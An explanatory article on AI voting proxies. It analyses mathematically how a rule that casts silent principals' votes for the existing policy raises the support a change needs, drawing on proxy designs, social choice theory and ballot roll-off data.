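# How a Status-Quo Default for AI Voting Proxies Raises the Support That Change Needs

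## What an AI proxy can do when its principal has said nothing

An AI voting proxy is an AI system that votes on behalf of one person, its principal, based on information about that person's views. Most current designs run on large language models, which can use a person's past votes, interview answers and chat history to vote on a proposal the person has never read. Researchers and companies have proposed or built proxies for citizens, shareholders and members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are online groups whose members vote, usually with crypto tokens, on how to spend shared funds and change shared software. The main argument for proxies is that people don't have time to study every question put to a vote.

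Because of the same shortage of time, a proxy will often face a question on which its principal has said nothing. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund manager Vanguard ran a pilot letting small investors choose how the fund should vote their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in. AI proxies could vote for the other 98%, but somebody has to decide what the proxies should do when those investors have given no instructions.

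### One vote, counted in different ways

Suppose 100 principals each have a proxy, and the vote is on whether to change an existing policy. Forty principals have said they want the change, 20 have said they oppose it, and 40 have said nothing. The change needs more than half of the votes cast to pass.

If the proxies of the silent 40 cast no vote, the change passes by 40 to 20. If those proxies vote for the existing policy, the change fails by 40 to 60. Everyone's opinion is the same in both counts, but the change needs the support of 31 of the 60 people who spoke under the first rule and 51 under the second.

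An expressed vote is based on a view the principal has stated on the question, and a principal who has stated no view on it is unspecified. Under the status-quo default, a proxy votes for the existing policy when its principal is unspecified. Under abstention, the proxy casts no vote in that case, so only expressed votes decide the outcome.

A proxy can also cast an inferred vote, which it predicts from other things it knows about a silent principal. In the example, the change passes if the proxies predict that at least 11 of the silent 40 would support it, and fails otherwise. If the silent principals lean two to one in favour, as the others do, it passes by about 67 to 33.

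The same numbers can give different results under other majority rules. An absolute majority is more than half of everyone entitled to vote, whether or not they vote. With 100 people entitled, the change would need 51 votes and would fail even under abstention. So if everyone entitled to vote has a proxy, the status-quo default makes a simple majority rule equivalent to an absolute majority rule. A supermajority is a required share of votes larger than one half, such as 60% or two thirds. Under abstention, the change gets exactly two thirds of the votes, which is enough for a 60% rule and for a rule requiring "at least" two thirds, but not for one requiring "more than" two thirds.

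The difference between abstaining and voting no matters a good deal. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) classifies an option in a DAO vote as a rejection if it cancels the proposed change, and as an abstention if it leaves the decision to other voters. The status-quo default moves every principal who has stated no preference from abstaining to rejecting.

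The documentation for DeGov, a tool for running DAO votes, gives an example of a rule that counts abstentions separately from no votes. A proposal needs at least 1,000 participants and more yes votes than no votes, so it passes with 600 yes, 300 no and 200 abstaining. It would still have passed, by 600 to 500, if the 200 abstentions had counted as no votes, so counting silence against change does not alter every result. If 300 had abstained and been counted as no votes, the vote would have tied. DeGov also counts a recorded "abstain" towards the 1,000 participants, but a proxy that does not vote at all would not add to that total.

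### Staying out, or asking

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users, is the clearest working example of a system whose proxies can abstain. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site as of May 2026, when it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges that memory sufficient to represent the user, and abstains from the rest.

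What an agent can do is less clear in a deliberation, where it writes an opinion for its user and ranks a pool of candidate statements instead of voting yes or no. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, then uses the rankings to pick the winner. The prompt for writing opinions tells the agent to say that it has no clear position if the user's profile gives no clear signal. The ranking prompt that Low and colleagues print has no such option and asks for a full order from best to worst. An agent could apparently say that it has no position and still influence the outcome by ranking every statement.

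The proxy can also ask its principal. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders in AI Frontiers, describes a proxy that votes without consulting a person when their voting history and past conversations clearly indicate a position. When it cannot determine the position with confidence, it asks. It can also guess the person's answer to a new question and check the guess with them, which shows both the person and the proxy how reliable it is. Each owner decides how often the proxy contacts them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a similar system in February 2026, in which a personal agent would infer most of its owner's votes and ask the owner directly about important questions.

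Research on AI agents often counts asking for missing information as a kind of abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether language-model agents know when not to act, gives an agent credit if it asks for essential information it lacks or states that it cannot proceed. An agent that "proceeds with a default without surfacing the ambiguity to the user" gets no credit. A proxy would fail by that standard if it voted for the existing policy whenever its principal had stated no preference, without telling the principal.

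A proxy can ask its owner how to vote, but the owner may not reply before the vote closes. The AI Frontiers essay has no rule for this case. The proxy then has to abstain, infer what the owner would want or fall back on a default.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind study, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided the problem by interviewing everyone on the topic first. Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order. In one, an agent presented four priorities for an AI safety budget, asked the participant how to divide the money, asked two follow-up questions, and then argued for the participant in a discussion among agents. If the participant gave little or no usable input, the agent was told not to invent positions for them, or to accept or reject proposals on their behalf.

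The study didn't need a rule for counting the vote of a principal who had said nothing, because the discussion ended in a budget drafted by another AI agent, with no yes-or-no vote. (Its "status quo baseline" is a process in which a single AI interviews people and writes the budget alone, and is unrelated to how silent people vote.) Silence probably still reduced a person's influence. In Anthis and colleagues' separate experiments with simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages pulled the final budget closer to what their principals wanted, so an agent with little to pass on would presumably pull it less. A status-quo default would instead give a quiet person's influence to the side opposing change.

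### Filling the silence with a prediction

The shareholder design goes furthest towards inference. Fulay and colleagues propose that a language model estimate, for every investor in a fund, the probability that this investor would approve a given proposal. The fund then adds up the estimates, weighting each by the investor's stake:

$$\text{estimated support} = \sum_i v_i \pi_i$$

where $v_i$ is investor $i$'s fraction of the money in the fund and $\pi_i$ is the predicted probability of approval. The fund can split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Everyone gets a number, including people who have never mentioned the subject, so the formula has no separate category for an unspecified principal. The proposal does recommend collecting investors' views at the start and updating them regularly, which would shrink the number of blind guesses.

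Event Horizon, a company that runs voting agents for DAO members, operates a system of this general kind. According to its *Technical specifications*, each new proposal triggers a run of the language model for every registered agent. The model receives the agent's personality and memory, the proposal, and supporting material such as forum threads, and it returns a vote (for, against or abstain) with reasons. *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a proposal on the Arbitrum DAO forum, adds that the agents follow their users' general preferences and that users can override them at any time. So an agent usually infers how its user would vote. It can also abstain, but the specifications do not link abstention to an empty memory. All the agents share the same model and documents and differ only in personality and memory, so for a user who has told the agent nothing, the vote would come largely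 from the model.

Abstentions occur in practice. Goverland (2025), an app that tracks DAO votes, lists an October 2025 vote in Event Horizon's pool on a new quorum rule for Arbitrum: 254 for, 40 against and 84 abstaining. The tally doesn't show why those 84 abstained, so they may or may not be cases of silence. Counting them against the change would have cut its support from 86% to 67% without changing the result.

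A proxy can also infer the votes of people who would otherwise abstain. *Generative AI voting* (2024) reports a simulation based on a real vote, the City Idea campaign, in which 126 of 252 voters, those with low engagement, abstained. When language models voted on behalf of 94 of them, some of the original winners that had lost because of the abstentions won again.

Habermolt offers some evidence on how much of a prediction comes from the principal and how much from the model. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, using cosine similarity, a score that rises towards 1 as two texts get closer in meaning. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory, without an interview on the topic, had a mean similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions that followed a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory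 opened with the same phrase, although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory to draw on.

More memory did not seem to help. Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more like their neighbours (a correlation of 0.15). Switching models may not help either, since 107 opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, averaged 0.747.

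Low and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's own leanings on a topic come through in place of what it knows about the user. They note that the gap could come from how the agent conducts the interview, how it turns the transcript into an opinion, what it saves to memory, or which deliberations it chooses to join, and that their comparison does not separate these. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since people sometimes do agree. The sample is small, with 33 opinions, and comes from users who chose to talk about that topic and may well have had more distinctive views on it to begin with.

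Still, if something like this holds for yes-or-no votes, the errors in inferred votes would tend to lean in the same direction instead of cancelling out. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) finds that pattern in simulated elections, where a group's vote share was off by 10 points or more even when individual predictions were about 85% accurate. Designers also can't count on principals to catch the mistakes. Of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

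### No declared status-quo default, and two near misses

None of these designs has an explicit rule that a proxy votes for the existing policy when its principal has said nothing. The proxies abstain, ask the principal, infer a preference, or combine these approaches. A status-quo default is therefore still hypothetical among these designs, but two of them could come close to it by accident.

The shareholder proposal leaves open whether to round each investor's probability to a yes or no before adding them up. Suppose the 100 principals in the earlier example have equal stakes, and the model, knowing little about the silent 40, gives each a 45% chance of supporting the change. Without rounding, the silent 40 add 18 votes to the 40 expressed in favour, and the change passes with 58%. With rounding, each 45% becomes a vote against, so support falls to 40% and the change fails, exactly as it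 would under a status-quo default. If the model instead put each chance slightly above 50%, rounding would turn all 40 into votes for the change.

The other is Habermolt's treatment of new options. When an agent adds a candidate statement to a deliberation, the agents that have already ranked the pool have no view on it, but the Schulze method needs complete rankings. The site therefore inserts the new statement at the median of each agent's earlier ranking. If an agent had ranked eight statements, the ninth would go between its fourth and fifth. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position. It is unbiased relative to the pool as a whole, but may not be relative to the statement currently in the lead. If more than half of the agents have the leader in the top half of their rankings, which seems likely, the new statement starts out losing the head-to-head comparison before any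 agent has considered it. Agents could reverse that by changing their rankings later, but it is unclear how often they do. The Habermolt data contain exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which could mean that agents rarely rank again or that the site stores only the latest version.

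## Calculating the support that change needs

The effect of a status-quo default on a vote depends mostly on the default share, $u$, which is the fraction of all counted votes that proxies cast by default. Expressed support, $p$, is the fraction of expressed votes that favour change. In the earlier example of 100 principals, 40 were silent, so $u$ is 40%, and 40 of the 60 who spoke supported change, so $p$ is two thirds.

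### From default share to required support

If a fraction $u$ of the votes are defaults, the other $1-u$ are expressed votes. Supporters of change cast a fraction $p$ of those, so as fractions of all votes counted:

$$\text{votes for change} = p(1-u)$$

$$\text{votes for the existing policy} = (1-p)(1-u) + u$$

Under a simple majority rule, change needs more than half of the total:

$$p(1-u) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

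Dividing both sides by $1-u$ gives the required support:

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-u)}$$

Under abstention, the silent principals' votes also drop out of the total, so change needs more than half of $1-u$ instead of more than half of all votes. The condition becomes $p(1-u) > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u)$. The factor $1-u$ cancels, so $p$ must exceed one half whatever $u$ is.

Required support can also be written as a ratio of supporters to opponents among the people who spoke. At the threshold, opponents make up $1 - \frac{1}{2(1-u)}$, or $\frac{1-2u}{2(1-u)}$, of the expressed votes. Dividing the supporters' share by the opponents' share gives:

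$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1}{1-2u}$$

| Default share ($u$) | Expressed support must exceed | Supporters per opponent must exceed | Yes votes needed in a count of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1 | 501 of 1,000 expressed |
| 10% | 55.6% | 1.25 | 501 of 900 expressed |
| 20% | 62.5% | 1.67 | 501 of 800 expressed |
| 25% | 66.7% | 2 | 501 of 750 expressed |
| 33.3% | 75% | 3 | 501 of 667 expressed |
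| 40% | 83.3% | 5 | 501 of 600 expressed |
| 50% | 100% | no ratio is enough | impossible: only 500 expressed |

The last column probably shows the effect most clearly. Change always needs 501 yes votes, but fewer people can supply them as the default share grows. At 50%, even unanimous support among the remaining voters produces only a 500–500 tie, which fails under a rule of "more than half", and above 50% change loses outright.

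The required support also rises faster as $u$ increases. Raising $u$ from 0 to 10% adds 5.6 percentage points, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds 16.7.

Someone who already knows the expressed support can turn the formula round and find the default share at which change stops passing:

$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

With 60% expressed support, change fails once defaults reach 16.7% of the count, and with 52% the threshold drops to 3.8%. So in a close vote, even a small number of silent principals can reverse the result.

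Change passes only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than the number of defaults, which can be checked quickly without fractions. In the example of 100 principals, supporters lead by 20 but there are 40 defaults, so change fails. In the Event Horizon vote on Arbitrum's quorum rule, the lead of 214 was far larger than the number of abstentions.

### Rules that already require more than half

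Some votes need a larger share than half to begin with. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, call the general form a simple $q$-majority: yes votes must exceed a fraction $q$ of the yes and no votes together. A status-quo default adds its votes to the no side, so the condition is $p(1-u) > q$, and:

$$p > \frac{q}{1-u}$$

A default share of 20% raises every requirement by a quarter, because each is divided by 0.8. A 60% rule becomes a 75% rule for the people who spoke, and a two-thirds rule becomes an 83.3% rule. Under the two-thirds rule, supporters have to outnumber opponents by more than five to one, compared with two to one under abstention.

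Change becomes impossible once $u$ reaches $1-q$, which is 40% for a 60% rule, one third for a two-thirds rule and 25% for a three-quarters rule. (If the rule asks for "at least" two thirds, a change with unanimous support can still pass when defaults are exactly one third, but not when they are higher.) A group that chose a supermajority rule to protect its constitution could therefore lose the ability to amend it after introducing proxies.

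A simple majority with a fixed default share is equivalent to a supermajority rule for expressed votes. A default share of 25%, for example, gives the same results as a two-thirds rule under abstention. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) prove the same equivalence in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* for virtual votes that a voting system deliberately adds for the status quo. In a proxy system, the default share instead depends on how many principals happen to be silent.

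### Measuring the default share

The formula is simple, but it's easy to put the wrong number into it when only some people use proxies. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to vote on a change:

- 400 vote directly.
- 200 have proxies and have told them how to vote.
- 200 have proxies and have said nothing, so the proxies vote for the existing policy.
- 200 have no proxy and don't vote, so nobody counts them.

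Of the 800 votes counted, 200 are defaults, so $u$ is 25% and the required support is two thirds. Change needs more than 400 of the 600 expressed votes.

The default share of the vote is the 200 defaults divided by the 800 votes cast, or 25%, and change needs 401 yes votes to pass. Dividing the defaults by all 1,000 people instead gives 20%, which would put the threshold at 376 yes votes, but that many would lose by 376 to 424. Dividing by the 400 people with proxies gives 50%, which would wrongly imply that change is impossible. A company that runs proxies might well publish the 50% figure, but it measures how often the proxies lack instructions rather than the default share of the vote.

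Expressed support has to include everyone who expressed a view, directly or through a proxy. If 60% of the direct voters and 80% of the instructed proxies favour the change, it gets 240 plus 160, or 400, yes votes. Expressed support is then exactly two thirds, and the vote is tied at 400 each, so the change fails, one vote short of a majority. Averaging the two percentages would give 70% and wrongly suggest that the change passes.

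Inferred votes need a separate term, because they are neither expressed views nor automatic votes for the existing policy. Suppose a fraction $i$ of the votes counted are inferred and a fraction $r$ of those favour change. Under a simple majority rule, change then passes if:

$$p(1-u-i) + ri > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Combining the inferred votes with the expressed ones would still predict the result correctly, but $p$ would no longer measure what people had said.

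The same formula works with weights in place of people where votes carry different weights, as in a company or most DAOs. The default share is the weight of the default votes divided by the total weight counted, and expressed support is the supporters' weight divided by the weight of all expressed votes. The required support therefore depends on how much weight the silent voters hold rather than how many of them there are. Suppose all 100 investors in a fund have proxies and 10 of them are silent. If those 10 own 40% of the fund, the required support is 83.3% of the remaining stake. If they own 2%, it is 51.0%.

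Low participation can make the default share very high. If a fund gave every investor a proxy with a status-quo default, and instructions covered only 2% of the stake (borrowing the opt-in rate from the Vanguard pilot), $u$ would be 98%, and no proposal for change could pass under a simple majority rule, even if every investor who gave instructions supported it.

### When everyone has a proxy

If proxies default to the status quo instead of abstaining, change needs yes votes from more than half of the expressed votes and defaults combined, rather than more than half of the expressed votes alone. In the example of 1,000 people, this raises the requirement from more than 300 yes votes to more than 400. If the last 200 people also got proxies and said nothing, change would need more than 500 yes votes, an absolute majority of everyone entitled to vote.

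When everyone entitled to vote either votes directly or has a proxy that must vote yes or no, the number of votes counted equals the number of people entitled to vote, so a majority of votes cast is also a majority of those entitled. Miller (2015) notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that in ordinary elections, simple and absolute majority rule are likewise equivalent if no voter abstains or is indifferent. The default ensures that nobody abstains by turning each silence into a vote against change. A rule requiring two thirds of votes cast therefore requires two thirds of everyone entitled to vote, which the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Majorities*, a set of definitions from Germany's federal election authority, calls an absolute two-thirds majority.

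So the effect of the rule in the group's constitution can change a lot without any change to its wording. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, argues that any majority rule is incomplete until it specifies "a majority of what?" He uses the same 40–20–40 split as the example in the previous section, for a legislature of 100 members, to show that changing the group the majority is measured against can have a larger effect than raising the required share from one half to two thirds.

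The table above helps with one of Vermeule's puzzles. For most constitutional amendments, each house of the Indian parliament needs both an absolute majority of its members and two thirds of those present and voting, and the puzzle is which is harder to get. Missing members affect an absolute majority in the same way as defaults, and at a default share of 25% it requires two thirds of expressed votes. The absolute majority is therefore harder to get when more than a quarter of members don't vote, and the two-thirds vote is harder when fewer are missing.

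Politicians noticed long ago that an absolute majority sounds milder than it is. At the American constitutional convention in 1787, Roger Sherman proposed that treaties should need a majority of the whole Senate instead of two thirds of the senators present. When another delegate objected that this gave less security, Sherman replied that it would be "less embarrassing". Vermeule points out that the objection held only if nearly every senator attended. With 26 senators, an absolute majority was 14, and two thirds of 21 is also 14, so the two rules required the same number of votes once five senators were absent. In a later version of the article, *Absolute Majority Rules* (2007), Vermeule defends such rules partly because they "combine supermajoritarian effects with majoritarian symbolism". A status-quo default also has both features, but the people who wrote the majority rule may not have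 known they were choosing them.

The equivalence has one gap, because some principals may tell their proxies to abstain. That is a clear instruction even though it isn't a view on the question. If the proxies obey, those votes leave the count, and the result is a rule somewhere between a simple and an absolute majority. Suppose 460 people support a change, 290 oppose it, 150 say nothing and 100 ask their proxies to abstain. The change falls short of the 501 votes needed for an absolute majority, but it passes by 460 to 440 if the silent 150 count against it and the 100 abstentions are left out.

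Laruelle and Valenciano describe this rule for parliaments. They call it a "majority of non abstaining voters" and, as far as they knew in 2010, nobody had ever used it. Members who stay at home count as no votes, while members who attend and abstain are left out of the count. Laruelle and Valenciano also observe that under an absolute majority, an indifferent voter cannot avoid helping one side, because abstaining, staying at home and voting no all have the same effect. A proxy system with a status-quo default puts its silent principals in that position, and they may not know it.

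### Why the default is not neutral between options

Simple majority rule has a well-known mathematical justification, which the status-quo default gives up. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options. Each member prefers one option, prefers the other or is indifferent. May proved that simple majority rule, with indifferent members left out of the comparison, is the only rule that meets four conditions:

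- **Decisiveness:** every possible set of answers leads to exactly one result, which can be a tie.
- **Anonymity:** if two people swap answers, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone reverses their preference, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, from opposition or from indifference, that option wins.

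The running example shows why no other rule meets the conditions. There are 40 supporters, 20 opponents and 40 silent principals, whose silence counts as indifference for now. Suppose a rule keeps the existing policy, as the status-quo default does. If everyone who spoke reverses their view, there are 20 supporters and 40 opponents, and neutrality requires the change to win. But turning 20 of the original supporters into opponents gives the same numbers. The existing policy was already winning and has gained votes, so positive responsiveness requires it to win again. By anonymity, two votes with the same numbers must have the same result, so the rule contradicts itself. The same argument works for any lead, however small, and *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches the general proof. If the two sides are equal, reversing everyone's view leaves the numbers unchanged,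 so the only neutral result is a tie.

The status-quo default avoids the contradiction by giving up neutrality. It keeps the existing policy whether a change has 20 supporters and 40 opponents or 40 supporters and 20 opponents. If everyone has a proxy and ties go to the existing policy, the default meets May's other three conditions: it is decisive, it treats all principals alike, and extra support never hurts an option. A two-thirds requirement for one option, which Hansen (2009) gives as an example in a set of slides, also fails only neutrality.

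When only some people have proxies, the default also breaks anonymity. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people entitled to vote, and only Ana has a proxy. If Ben votes for change and Ana says nothing, her proxy votes against and the change fails on a tie. If Ana supports the change and Ben says nothing, it passes by one vote to none. Both cases have one supporter and one silent person, but the result depends on which of them has the proxy. Weighted voting by shareholders also breaks anonymity, though Miller notes that it does so by design. With proxies, it would be a side effect of who had signed up.

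Neutrality is not always desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the presumption of innocence as a case where favouring one option may be justified, since a jury is supposed to lean towards acquittal. A group might have similar reasons to protect some of its policies. Even ordinary majority rule usually departs slightly from neutrality, because a tied proposal normally fails, but this affects only one level of support, while the default affects a wide range of levels.

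May's theorem is also less useful for choosing between abstention and inferred votes. It covers rules that use one of three answers from each person (for, against or indifferent). If silence is counted as indifference, abstention is the only rule that meets the theorem's conditions. But silent principals may not be indifferent, since some will have a view that they never told their proxy. A proxy that infers votes uses other information about its principals, so the theorem neither supports it nor rules it out.

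### Which policy came first

Without neutrality, the result depends on which option is already in place as well as on what people want. Suppose a town is choosing between speed limits of 20 and 30 miles per hour, and the default share is 20%. Whichever limit is in force, the other needs more than 62.5% of expressed votes to replace it. A 20 mph limit therefore survives unless its support falls below 37.5%. If support for 20 mph is anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, the town keeps its current limit.

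Two towns with identical opinions could therefore keep different limits for as long as those opinions and the default share stay the same. If 55% of the people who spoke in each town prefer 20, the town that started with 30 will keep it, however many times it votes.

The width of this band, as a fraction of expressed votes, is:

$$\frac{1}{2(1-u)} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2(1-u)}\right) = \frac{u}{1-u}$$

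The range of support in which either policy would survive as the status quo is 11.1 percentage points wide at a default share of 10%, 25 points at 20% and 66.7 points at 40%. At 50% it covers the whole scale, so either policy, once in place, would survive even if everyone who spoke opposed it.

Once a policy passes, the default votes that counted against it count in its favor. Suppose that in a count of 1,000, with 200 defaults, 510 people vote for the lower speed limit and 290 against. The limit passes by 510 to 490. A year later, 480 of the 800 people who express a view want the old limit back. The 200 default votes now go to the lower limit because it has become the status quo, although the people they represent have said nothing in the meantime. The repeal fails by 480 to 520.

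This matters most when a policy passes without broad support. Vermeule gives an example from a legislature of 100 members in which a bill passes by 26 to 25 because many members are away, though the full chamber would have rejected it by 74 to 26. When everyone returns, a repeal still fails if 24 of the members who were absent vote against it because they dislike reopening settled questions. The vote is then 50–50, and the law stays. Those 24 members have a reason for their vote, such as wanting stable rules or having more urgent business. Under a status-quo default, AI proxies would vote the same way for principals who might have no such reason.

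### A law about to expire

So far "the existing policy" has had an obvious meaning. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) describes the usual case, in which a yes vote favours moving to a new state of affairs and a no vote favours the present one. If a city votes on moving its hospital, a no vote keeps the hospital where it is. If a city without a hospital votes on building one, a no vote leaves it without one.

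A law with an expiry date doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose a law ends at midnight on 31 December, and a vote on renewing it takes place that morning. The status-quo default could put the silent principals on the yes side, because renewal would keep the law in force, or on the no side, because the law lapses unless it is renewed.

If the existing policy is the law in force, the defaults count as votes for renewal. Renewal then passes if $p(1-u) + u > \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is now expressed support for renewal. Rearranged, this is:

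$$p > \frac{1-2u}{2(1-u)}$$

At a default share of 20%, renewal needs more than 37.5% of expressed votes if the existing policy is taken to be the current law, because the defaults then count for renewal. If the existing policy is instead taken to be whatever happens when the vote fails, the defaults count against renewal, which then needs more than 62.5%. With 1,000 votes counted and the 800 expressed votes split evenly, the law is renewed by 600 to 400 in the first case and lapses by 400 to 600 in the second.

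Timing can make the same difference. Shapiro and Talmon treat the status quo as changing over time, through a group's own decisions and outside events. On that view, the law is the status quo on 31 December, and its absence is the status quo on 1 January. A vote to keep the law would have the same effect on people's lives as a vote the next day to bring it back, but keeping it would need 37.5% support and bringing it back would need 62.5%. Opponents of the law would have a strong reason to delay the vote by a day.

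A proxy's instructions could settle this by accident. "Vote no if the principal has stated no view" and "vote for the existing policy if the principal has stated no view" have the same effect on most proposals. On a renewal, however, the first is a vote to let the law lapse, while the second may be a vote to keep it. Under the first instruction, silent principals also count against the law if the question is "Should the law be renewed?" but for it if the question is "Should the law be allowed to lapse?"

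Defining the existing policy as whatever follows from a failed vote gives a clear answer in most cases, because the rules normally specify what happens if a proposal fails. But when a temporary law comes up for renewal, a principal who has said nothing because they are content with the law would have a proxy that votes to end it. Defining the existing policy as the law in force avoids this, but makes a temporary law hard to get rid of, which defeats the purpose of an expiry date. At a default share of 50%, a single expressed vote in favour would be enough to renew it.

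The same problem would come up regularly with annual budgets, temporary emergency powers and fixed-term appointments. Whoever decides what counts as the existing policy decides where a fraction $u$ of the votes will go. Under abstention, that decision doesn't affect any votes, and renewing a law takes more than half of the expressed votes whichever policy counts as the existing one.

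## Tracking how the requirement changes between votes

A group that writes a two-thirds rule into its constitution keeps that rule until it openly decides to change it. For example, in November 2024 Californians voted on Proposition 5, which would have lowered the support needed for some housing and infrastructure bonds from two thirds to 55%. CapRadio's *Here's what we know about how California voted on 2024 state propositions* (2024) reported early results with 56.6% of voters against it.

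A status-quo default can change the requirement without anyone deciding to change it. Under a simple majority rule, a fall in the default share from 25% to 9.1% would lower the requirement from two thirds of expressed votes to 55%, the same reduction that Proposition 5 would have made for bonds.

Suppose 60% of the principals who have instructed their proxies support a proposal. It fails at a default share of 20%, which requires 62.5% support, and passes at 15%, which requires 58.8%. In a count of 1,000, the vote is 480 for and 520 against in the first case, and 510 for and 490 against in the second. The only difference is that 50 more principals have instructed their proxies, 30 in favour and 20 against. The 20 opponents' instructions didn't affect the count, because their proxies were already voting no. Opponents of a change therefore have less reason than supporters to instruct their proxies,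 which probably helps to keep the default share high.

The requirement also varies between issues. On a familiar question where only 5% of the votes are defaults, change needs 52.6% of expressed votes. On a new one where 45% are defaults, it needs 90.9%.

### How much silence varies in ordinary elections

Since the default is still hypothetical, the nearest evidence comes from people who turn up to vote and then skip a question. Political scientists call this roll-off or drop-off. Citizens Union's *Down Ballot Races and Even Year Local Elections* (2025), a report by a New York civic group, finds that ballot questions are among the contests voters skip most often. It compares turnout at the top of the ballot with turnout on questions further down:

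- In Los Angeles in 2022, turnout on the last city proposal was 42%, only 1.5 percentage points lower than at the top.
- In El Paso in 2024, 40% of voters chose a president and 34% answered the proposal at the end of the ballot.
- In New York City's odd-year elections, turnout averaged 25% for mayor and 16% for the first ballot question.

The pattern isn't universal. In San Francisco in 2019, 19,000 more people voted on a ballot proposal than for mayor.

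The share of voters who skip a question also varies within a single ballot. Dakota Free Press' *Except for IM 25, 2018 Ballot Measures Prompt Less Interest* (2018) estimates that between 8,000 and 31,000 South Dakota voters skipped each of that year's five measures, or about 2% to 9% of those who voted for governor. In California in 2024, totals in the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2024) imply that 6.9% of voters gave no valid answer on a school bond (Proposition 2). The figure was 6.2% for both the right to marry (Proposition 3) and a water and wildfire bond (Proposition 4), so the subject made less difference than one might expect.

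The table shows what change would need if election officials counted each skipped question as a vote for the existing policy.

| Vote | Voters who skipped the question | Expressed support must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, last city proposal, 2022 | 3% | 52% |
| California, Proposition 2, 2024 | 7% | 54% |
| South Dakota, most skipped measure, 2018 | 9% | 55% |
| El Paso, last proposal, 2024 | 15% | 59% |
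| New York City, first question, odd-year average | 36% | 78% |

California's ballot also had two contests in which opinion was nearly the same but the share of voters who abstained differed. Adam Schiff and Steve Garvey ran against each other twice on the same day, once for a full Senate term and once for the last weeks of the existing term. Schiff won 58.9% of the vote in the first contest and 58.8% in the second, but 4.9% of voters skipped the first and 6.8% skipped the second.

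Some of the variation comes from wording. *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off*, by the political scientists Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey (2011), covers 1,211 statewide measures from 1997 to 2007. More voters skipped a measure when its title and summary were harder to read, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2020*. By Ballotpedia's own scores for 2020, titles written by state legislatures took an average of 19 years of schooling to understand, and the hardest took 76.

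The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes experiments by Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2022) with 240 registered voters in Ohio. When an obscure initiative used uncommon words and jargon, people tended to vote no or not vote at all. If proxies abstained for the people who didn't vote, only the no votes would count against the initiative. A status-quo default would also count the non-votes against it, so whoever drafts the question could raise the requirement by writing it badly. An AI proxy could reduce this effect by explaining the question to its principal, but only if they discuss it before the vote.

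Roll-off probably understates the default share in a proxy system, because it leaves out everyone who did not cast a ballot. Californians approved Propositions 2, 3 and 4 with between 58.7% and 62.6% of the vote. Counting skipped questions as votes against would have raised the requirement to no more than 54%, and all three would still have passed. But if every registered voter in California had a proxy, and the proxies of those who gave no answer had voted for the existing policy, the default share would have been about 33%. Each proposition would then have needed about 75% of expressed votes, and all three would have failed.

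The date of the vote could matter even more. On the first ballot question in New York City in 2024, a presidential year, turnout was 51%. If everyone else had had a proxy with a status-quo default, change would have needed 98% of expressed votes. In an odd-numbered year with 16% turnout, even unanimous support would have fallen short. The requirement might be lower with real proxy systems, since telling a proxy one's view may take less effort than going to a polling station, and more people might do it.

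### The chance that a change passes

The effect of a higher requirement depends on how often support falls between the old requirement and the new one. Suppose expressed support varies across proposals along a bell curve (a normal distribution), with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Support is then between 40% and 60% on about two thirds of proposals. Without defaults, half of all proposals pass. At a default share of 10%, a proposal needs 55.6% support, which is 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and its chance of passing falls to 29%. At a default share of 20%, it needs 62.5%, or 1.25 standard deviations above, and the chance falls to 11%.

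Defaults have a much larger effect in a model where each person who expresses a view decides by flipping a fair coin. With 10,000 such people, the number of yes votes has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of only 50, because the individual flips mostly cancel out. If 200 default votes for the status quo are added, less than 2% of the count, change needs at least 5,101 yes votes. That is about two standard deviations above the average, so change has about a 2% chance of passing.

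| Defaults added to 10,000 expressed votes | Default share | Chance if support varies by 10 points | Chance if voters flip coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 48% | 16% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 46% | 2% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 1,111 | 10% | 29% | practically zero |
| 2,500 | 20% | 11% | practically zero |

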